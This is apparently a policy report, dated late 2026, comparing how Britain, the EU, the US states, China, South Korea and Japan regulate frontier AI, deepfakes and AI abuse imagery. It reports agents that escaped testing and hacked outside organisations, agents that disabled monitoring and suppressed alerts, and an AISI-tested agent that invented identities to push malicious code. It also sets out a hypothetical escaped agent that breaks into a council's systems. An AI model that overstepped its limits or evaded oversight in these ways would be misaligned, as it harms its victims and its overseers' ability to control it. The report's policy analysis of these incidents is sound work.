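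The defence should be most useful with large developers, which want to avoid a scandal and would otherwise have to guess whether their models can produce abusive material. It could also let the IWF test an open-weight model without the developer's help. But it permits testing without requiring it, and the power does not oblige developers to fix the problems that tests reveal. Some campaigners told the BBC that more was needed.

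### Fraud and foreign influence

When Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that criminals were using deepfakes to take people's money, Britain already had broad laws against such fraud. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to gain money by a false representation, whether the fraudster uses a cloned voice or a forged letter, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The Act has also long made it an offence to make, supply or possess a program for use in fraud. A general voice-cloning service is lawful unless its supplier knows it is designed for fraud or intends people to use it that way.

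Fraud is also a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so platforms must act against fake videos that promote investment scams. But the Act's content duties do not apply to an ordinary phone call. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup transferred about £20 million after a video meeting with fake versions of colleagues. A content rule would probably not have prevented that, although a second check on the payment might have. British banks must now refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, which gives banks a reason to look for suspicious payments.

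The main law against influence campaigns is the National Security Act 2023, which makes foreign interference a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. It can apply when someone acting for a foreign state misrepresents who they are or what happened. Platforms must also try to prevent foreign interference. The offence is hard to prove because a fake video looks the same whether it comes from a foreign intelligence agency or a British teenager, who may have broken no law. Investigators usually need evidence about the accounts and the money behind them, and the people responsible are often abroad.

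### A model on a private computer

Open-weight models are the hardest test for all these laws. Suppose a man downloads an image model and trains it further at home on photographs of a colleague to produce convincing nudes of her. Downloading the original model is lawful. Adapting it to make the nudes has been a crime since June, and creating each picture without her consent has been one since February. If he used photographs of a child instead, making or keeping any abuse image would also be a crime, and possessing the adapted model would be a further offence once ministers bring the new law into force.

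The original model's developer would probably have committed no offence in either case, because it had made a general-purpose tool. It would not know what the man had done, since the model sends no data back to it. Ofcom regulates services, and he is not using one. The site he downloaded the model from would record only another download of a common file.

Police would probably learn that someone had generated abusive images on his own computer only if he shared a picture, someone found the files, or officers seized the computer for another reason. Since 29 April, border officers have had the power to scan a device if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it contains child abuse images. Scanners that compare files with a database of known images could miss newly generated ones, so the value of this power depends partly on which technology ministers approve.

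A possession offence would help most when an offender has deleted the pictures but kept the model, because the police could prosecute without proving what he had made with it. Possessing a tool that digitally undresses adults is legal, so the police would have to prove that he had adapted, supplied or used it.

The law has a better chance against the people who distribute adapted models. Most abusers do not have the skill or patience to train a model, so they get one from somebody who does. An internet company that stores such a file for a user is protected from prosecution under the new offences only if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly when it finds out. A report from the IWF or the police could therefore get a model taken off a sharing site. Copies already downloaded would remain, and someone could adapt the original model again.

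In his October speech Narayan accepted that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". The only precautions that remain with an open-weight model are those its developer took before publishing it, such as leaving pornography out of the training data so that the model is worse at generating nude images. Users might undo even these by retraining the model, and no British content law requires developers to take them.

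### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. The EU prohibited the child abuse tools and the adult ones on the same day, whereas Britain brought in its offence on adult tools first.

The two approaches also differ in whom they punish. The AI Act regulates those who supply AI systems or use them professionally, and a company that breaks one of its prohibitions faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the man with the adapted model would fall under his own country's criminal law. Under British law, both he and the maker of an app could go to prison. For a large company, the European fine is probably the greater threat, because a prosecutor in England would have to prove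 a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

The EU's ban applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in Europe. Britain's offence applies to acts abroad only if the person or company is British, although supplying an app to people in England might count as an act in England. Neither law has much effect on the original open-weight model. The AI Act's prohibitions cover AI systems, meaning working products. A general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody builds it into an app or sets it up to run.

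## How other countries regulate the same models

Unlike Britain, the EU, California and South Korea have laws that put safety duties on developers of the most capable models. China checks AI services, mainly for political content, before the public can use them. Japan has an AI law without penalties. The US federal government, like the British government, tests models by agreement with their developers.

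Most of these rules are new. The European Commission could not fine a model developer until August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not require OpenAI to report it.

### The EU's duties on model developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, must keep technical documentation, give the businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

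Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that more than 30 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computing power used, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. This flexibility partly answers the objection that fixed thresholds go out of date.

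Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

The Act leaves a lot unclear, such as how quickly "without undue delay" is for an incident report. A code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers who sign it promise to send a first report within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

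- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cyber security breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

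Developers do not need the EU's approval before releasing a model. Under the code, they give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release it. They also have to let outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The EU therefore relies mostly on the developer's own evidence, as Britain does, but it can demand that evidence and check it.

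The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading or incomplete answers can also lead to a fine. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

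### Does the AI Act cover a laboratory test?

The Commission's first use of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

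The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

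Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discussed whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

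Parts of the Act's text support each side. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which hardly describes a model's escape.

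The Commission's case is probably weakest for experimental models like the ones OpenAI was testing. It would be stronger for any model already on sale in the EU when it escaped, because the exemption covers only the period before release. If the lawyers are right, the EU has the same gap that the British business committee wants to close with controls on training and internal use.

### Federal testing without a federal law

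The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California, New York and Illinois still had frontier AI laws in late 2026.

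CAISI, the US federal testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Like AISI, it relies on agreements with developers and cannot stop them from releasing a model.

The US government has little more formal authority over models than the UK government does, but it has far more power in practice because most of the leading developers are American companies and need its goodwill. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. These controls govern who may receive American technology, so they were not a judgment on whether the models were safe. But using them was more drastic than anything a regulator has yet done under a dedicated AI law.

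### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American law on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Computing power that developers use to refine a model after its initial training counts towards that total.

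The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Britain has no equivalent of this last duty, though one would give AISI some of the information it cannot demand at present.

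Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

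SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and then holds them to what they wrote. It does not require anyone outside the company to test a model, and it gives the state no power to stop a release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this approach on the grounds that rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while rules made too late may leave people exposed. On this view, the law's first job is to produce evidence for better laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from a free-market think tank suggests that a law of this kind need not divide people along the same lines as the British argument.

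California has also tried to keep its definitions up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the threshold. The legislature would have to pass any change.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must register with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A third state law, in Illinois, also takes effect in 2027.

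California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. A British MP or journalist would therefore learn little from these laws about a particular incident unless the developer or the state chose to disclose it.

### The attack that did not count

California's law passed its first serious test badly. The state concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

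- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

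The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the law's part on deception could have applied, and that part excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. California's attorney general has since pointed to a different OpenAI disclosure, from early October, that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). That looks closer to the deception the law covers, though the state would still have to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

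OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's proposed definition would cover an agent that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack. It might not include the agent in AISI's July test, which invented identities to push malicious code into a public project, because anyone could read that project's code.

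Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have kept to an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom has moved some way towards that view. In September 2026 he told state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He has also signed two laws on checking AI systems, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors.

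The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing at every stage from training to use, widen incident reporting, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. These proposals appeared on 18 November, the day the British business committee called for a regulator, and closely resemble the committee's own. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

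### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which were not written with AI in mind. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, and lawyers have used it against polluters and opioid companies.

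Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, but removed safeguards from them and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments.

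OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its work since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The first point is partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, but it is a weak defence against a claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

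California is seeking repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A thousand violations would cost them $5 million in total, which is small for OpenAI, so the orders and any loss of profits matter far more. A judge has not yet ruled on these requests.

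California has the best-known frontier AI statute in America, but it used much older and broader laws to respond to an incident. British ministers could cite this as evidence that a country can act without a dedicated law. However, Attorney General Rob Bonta was suing a company with its headquarters in San Francisco, and a British authority would be in a much weaker position to act against it.

### China's checks before launch

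China has the strictest pre-launch checks of the countries covered here, mostly on content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but exclude research and tools that a company uses only internally.

In China, providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company with its own model sends documents to the regulator's provincial office and gives officials accounts for testing. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. A company that builds an app on a registered model follows a lighter procedure.

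Under technical guidance from 2024, providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit is meant to stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything. The list of risks puts political content first, and also includes discrimination, breach of privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The 2023 measures require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid incitement to overturn the socialist system.

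China also has the most thorough labelling rules. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark content as AI-generated or suspected to be. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. None of these checks would apply to a British fraudster running a Chinese open-weight model at home.

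China's rules apply to services in China, so they also do little about more serious risks from models whose weights a developer publishes for the whole world to download. Official guidance from September 2025 discusses loss of control but is not binding. Rules on cyber incidents are much tougher. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a major incident within one hour, whether or not AI was involved.

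Britain could not copy the Chinese system without also adopting state approval of what models may say about politics. But China's registration procedure shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping its companies from competing. Chinese developers have remained a few months behind the American leaders while working under these rules.

### South Korea and Japan

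South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there.

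South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, about £15,000, and a developer that neglected its safety duties would face one only after disobeying an order to fix the problem. The South Korean government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. But the ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop a violation, which is more than any British authority can do to a model developer.

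Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, is closer to British policy. It calls on companies to cooperate with the government, lets ministers look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and contains no fines. In January 2026, when Grok was producing fake nudes, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, writes guidance on testing. The main difference from Britain is that Japan has a statute that gives officials a clear mandate to ask questions, though they cannot punish anyone for refusing to answer.

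### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out general criminal law and rules on particular kinds of content, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps.

| Place | Legal basis | Models covered | Pre-release testing | Incident reporting by developers | Power to halt | Maximum penalty | State testing body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
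| Britain | No frontier AI law | None by law | Voluntary | No duty | None specific to models | None specific to models | AISI |
| EU | AI Act, in force for models since August 2025 | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | By the developer, and usually by outsiders under the code | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office |
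| US federal | No frontier AI law | None by law | Voluntary | No duty | Export controls, for foreign access | None specific to models | CAISI |
| California | SB 53, since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Developer publishes its own assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None, though proposed | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Developer publishes its safety framework | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
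| China | Generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Public services in mainland China | Compulsory assessment and registration | General cyber rules, from one hour | Regulator can suspend a service | Fines under cyber and data laws | Cyberspace Administration |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Safety duties from 10^26 operations | By the developer, which reports results | No fixed deadline | Ministry can order a violation to stop | About £15,000 | Korean AI Safety Institute |
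| Japan | AI Promotion Act, since September 2025 | AI in general | Voluntary | No duty | None | None | Japan AI Safety Institute |

Britain's approach looks most like those of Japan and the American federal government. It is unusual in having a strong testing body with so little law behind it. AISI has published more testing than most of the bodies in the last column. The places with the strictest laws for developers do not have the most experienced testers. California, for example, has no testing body of its own and would have to rely on the independent organisations that its new laws are meant to encourage.

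### An escaped agent

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model in California. It has signed the European code of practice and sells other models in the EU. On a Monday, an agent gets onto the open internet and breaks into the computers of an English county council. It copies children's social care files and disables the system that pays foster carers, but nobody is hurt. The council notices on Wednesday morning, and on Friday the developer works out that its agent was responsible.

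In Britain the council has the main duty to report. It must tell the Information Commissioner's Office by Saturday morning, 72 hours after it noticed the breach, because people's personal data is at risk. It must also tell the families without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The current cyber security regulations do not cover councils, and the cyber bill as it stands would not either. The council would presumably still ask the National Cyber Security Centre for help. The developer does not have to report to anyone in Britain, though it might well tell AISI, with which it has a working relationship.

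California's law would probably not require a report either, because nobody has died or been injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the agent had deceived the developer's monitors to get out, the developer would have to consider whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, the developer would have 15 days from the discovery to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's 72-hour deadline, which applies from January, will not help much because the state's definition of an incident also mostly covers death, injury and catastrophe.

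The EU's rules come closest to covering the case. Under the code, the developer would have five days, until the following Wednesday, to tell the AI Office about a serious cyber security breach. But the developer could argue that the model was still in testing and therefore exempt, and that the harm took place outside the EU, while the Act is about risks to the EU. Both arguments are reasonable, so the AI Office would probably have to learn of the breach from the news and then request information, as it did this autumn.

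On a strict reading of all three sets of rules, only the council, which suffered the damage, would be certain to report the incident. It would not know that an AI developer was involved, or that the developer had the logs. The real case began in roughly this way, when the victim told OpenAI about the attack.

The answer changes if the agent attacks an ambulance service and a patient dies because of the delay:

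- The NHS trust would have 72 hours to report to its regulator under the current regulations, and 24 hours to send a first report under the bill.
- The developer would have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the agent still threatened lives, it would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
- The developer would have ten days to tell the AI Office about a death, or two days if it had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, assuming that the EU's rules apply to harm in Britain.

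Nobody abroad would have to tell the British government about an incident involving a foundation model. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, its own agencies and the US federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. The British government would depend on the US federal government or the developer to pass on a warning.

If the agent had attacked a Belgian ministry instead, the ministry itself would have had a duty to send an early warning within 24 hours, because the EU's cyber security directive covers central government. British law places no such duty on ministries, but Parliament could add one without debating frontier AI or foreign companies.

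### Enforcement so far

China has enforced its rules the most. Its regulator routinely registers services, and in the first phase of a campaign in spring 2025 it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. These cases mostly concerned content, fake identities and unregistered services, so they are evidence that a state can police its own market, but not evidence about dangerous abilities or loss of control.

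Elsewhere, regulators have not yet used most of the powers in the table. By 6 December the Commission had sent requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings, fined a model developer or withdrawn a model. No one seems to have been penalised under SB 53 either. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, the state has a portal and, since 17 November, a unit in the attorney general's office to enforce the Act. South Korea is still in its grace period for fines.

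Enforcement has also been slow. The attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days, but the EU didn't send its requests until October, roughly three months later, and California didn't file its suit until November. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards in the meantime, so the most urgent fixes came before any court or regulator ordered them. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have done as much without an investigation under way.

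Legal powers have so far had their clearest effect on how much information companies give regulators. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered inadequate, and got further replies once it used its power to request information. Byrne had no such power when Anthropic refused to give him METR's full report. The comparison is imperfect, because a parliamentary committee is not a regulator and nobody outside the Commission knows how complete the replies to the AI Office were. However, the companies that replied could be fined for leaving things out.

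California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the state's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27.

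## Whether Britain could enforce its own law on foreign developers

California could subpoena OpenAI because the company has its headquarters there. A British regulator would have to send its demands to the United States. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argues that a British law could lead the country to lose access to the leading models without removing the risks. He is right about access if developers would rather withhold a model than obey, and about the risks if Britain could not enforce its orders or if obeying them would make nobody much safer. The evidence so far suggests that a modest testing law would delay few launches and that Britain could enforce it against large American companies. It would do much less about open-weight models.

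### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have often blamed European law for late launches. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Product | Law blamed | Arrival in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Data protection | July 2023, nearly four months after Britain and the United States |
| OpenAI's advanced voice mode | AI Act | October 2024, about a month late |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act, a competition law | March 2025, about five months late |
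| Meta's AI assistant | Data protection | March 2025, nine months after Meta paused the launch |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Mainly data protection | Meta's licence still excluded developers based in the EU in April 2025 |

Most of the delayed products arrived within a year. Taylor Wessing (2024) expected short-term delays, whichever law a company cited. The companies' explanations for the delays deserve some suspicion, because a company that dislikes a law gains from blaming it. Apple was in dispute with the European Commission at the time, and none of the AI Act's duties had taken effect when OpenAI held back its voice mode.

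GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides better evidence than a list of famous cases because it systematically examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in either place.

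Elle Smith, who opposes the government's cyber amendment, cites the 7% as proof that regulation already delays British access. The evidence partly supports her. GovAI found 68 delays or non-releases, apparently counting the EU and Britain separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. But Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website, though European developers could build on the model from the start.

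The main cause of the delays was data protection law, which Britain already has in much the same form as the EU. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. It thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. This suggests that a British AI regulator could avoid many delays by publishing clear rules early. Copyright may matter more in future, since Euronews (2026) warned that the EU's review of its copyright rules could make advanced models harder to get if the revised rules were too rigid.

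Ministers can reasonably reply that GovAI's data end in May 2026, before the Commission could fine developers or restrict their models under the Act. It gained those powers on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers had less reason to hold back a model over rules that nobody could yet enforce. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so losing it would hurt them less. Repeating GovAI's count for launches since August would give strong evidence on whether enforceable rules lead developers to hold back models, especially if it covered the months after a first large fine.

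Restricted models are a separate problem. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (September 2026) describes a delay that American controls could explain as easily as European law. GovAI itself thinks US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation. Britain can do little to lower that barrier by declining to legislate.

### The developer's choice in numbers

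As an illustration, suppose an American developer has British sales of £1 billion a year and keeps £400 million of that after the cost of running its models. New models would add £40 million a year to that profit. Complying with a new British law then costs the developer £20 million a year for tests, staff and lawyers, and delays each of its three annual releases in Britain by a month. British customers therefore go three months of the year without the newest model, which costs the developer £10 million, a quarter of the added profit.

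| Developer's choice | Profit lost each year |
| --- | --- |
| Obey the law | £30 million |
| Withhold new models but keep selling old ones | £40 million |
| Withhold new models and lose a quarter of existing sales to a rival | £140 million |
| Leave Britain | £440 million |

On these numbers, the developer could credibly threaten to withhold its newest model, but a threat to leave the country would not be very credible. Obeying the law is only £10 million cheaper than withholding the model, and the risk of a fine could make withholding the cheaper choice. If the developer's worldwide revenue were £50 billion and the maximum fine were 3% of that, a 1% chance of the full fine each year would add £15 million to the expected cost of obeying.

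Competition is the main thing that would stop developers from withholding their models from Britain. If Google obeyed the law and OpenAI withheld its models instead, OpenAI's British customers could switch to Google. They would have no one to switch to if every developer withheld its models at once, but the American companies have rarely done that so far.

If British tests delayed the developer's launch worldwide by three months, the wait would cost it £500 million a year at the same margins. That is more than it would lose by leaving Britain, so it would have a reason to leave. A British law should therefore avoid delaying releases in other countries, and a short, fixed testing period would limit the cost of delay in Britain.

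A developer can stop giving AISI early access to its models without losing any sales. A legal right to test any model sold in Britain would give developers a reason to continue that access, but they could still wait until the last permitted day to hand over a model.

### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Britain's Online Safety Act already covers foreign internet companies, but Ofcom, which enforces it, has struggled to collect money from them. Oliver Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a Lords committee on 6 October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total.

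Fines are meant to change behaviour, so the share paid is not the only measure of their success. In September a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that four of the fined sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. When a pornography site without age checks blocks British users, Ofcom has largely achieved its aim, but if a frontier developer did the same, Britain would lose access to its model, which is what Reynolds fears.

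The American forum 4chan has resisted Ofcom most publicly. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information, and another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. On 15 September Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has immunity from such suits. He did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

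Preston Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. The judge added that they need not enforce foreign penalties in any case. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and hardly neutral, but Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, accepted in October that there may come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money".

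An AI regulator would face a weaker constitutional objection, because requiring developers to test a model for hacking ability interferes with speech less obviously than a rule about what people may post. But a fine for refusing the test would still be a foreign penalty.

Unlike 4chan, which told the court it had no presence or operations outside the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google has far more assets in Britain than either. Griffiths described recovery as relatively straightforward when a company has British assets, because Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and send in bailiffs. A Chinese laboratory with no British office would be much more like 4chan.

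Big companies also tend to fight in British courts rather than ignore them. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation, and Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the court found no disproportionate burden. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* describes another case about how Ofcom calculates fines. Even Preston Byrne says that only four of about 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's orders refused them. Open defiance therefore seems rare, though the other platforms may not have obeyed in full.

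Ofcom can also ask a court to cut a site off from payments or advertising, or to block it in Britain. It cannot do so merely because a company has not paid a fine, though Griffiths suggested that Parliament could change this. Blocking a frontier developer's model would be an awkward last resort, because British hospitals and businesses might depend on it. The process would also be slow, and a new model might be out of date before an AI regulator finished its first case. Graham Smith, a lawyer, argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that a regulator with powers as wide as Ofcom's needs safeguards that inevitably take time.

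Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok is the best upcoming test of whether Britain can enforce its law on foreign developers. If Ofcom fines X and X pays, ministers will find it harder to say that Britain cannot regulate a large American AI company.

### Pressure from Washington

Even if a British regulator won in court, the government might want it to back down. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations discriminate against American companies. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how British technology rules then became part of trade negotiations.

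In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed a Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. The deal soon stalled over food standards, digital taxes and online safety. Talks resumed in early 2026, but by late October the two governments had not settled the tax and online safety disputes, and companies had abandoned some of the investments.

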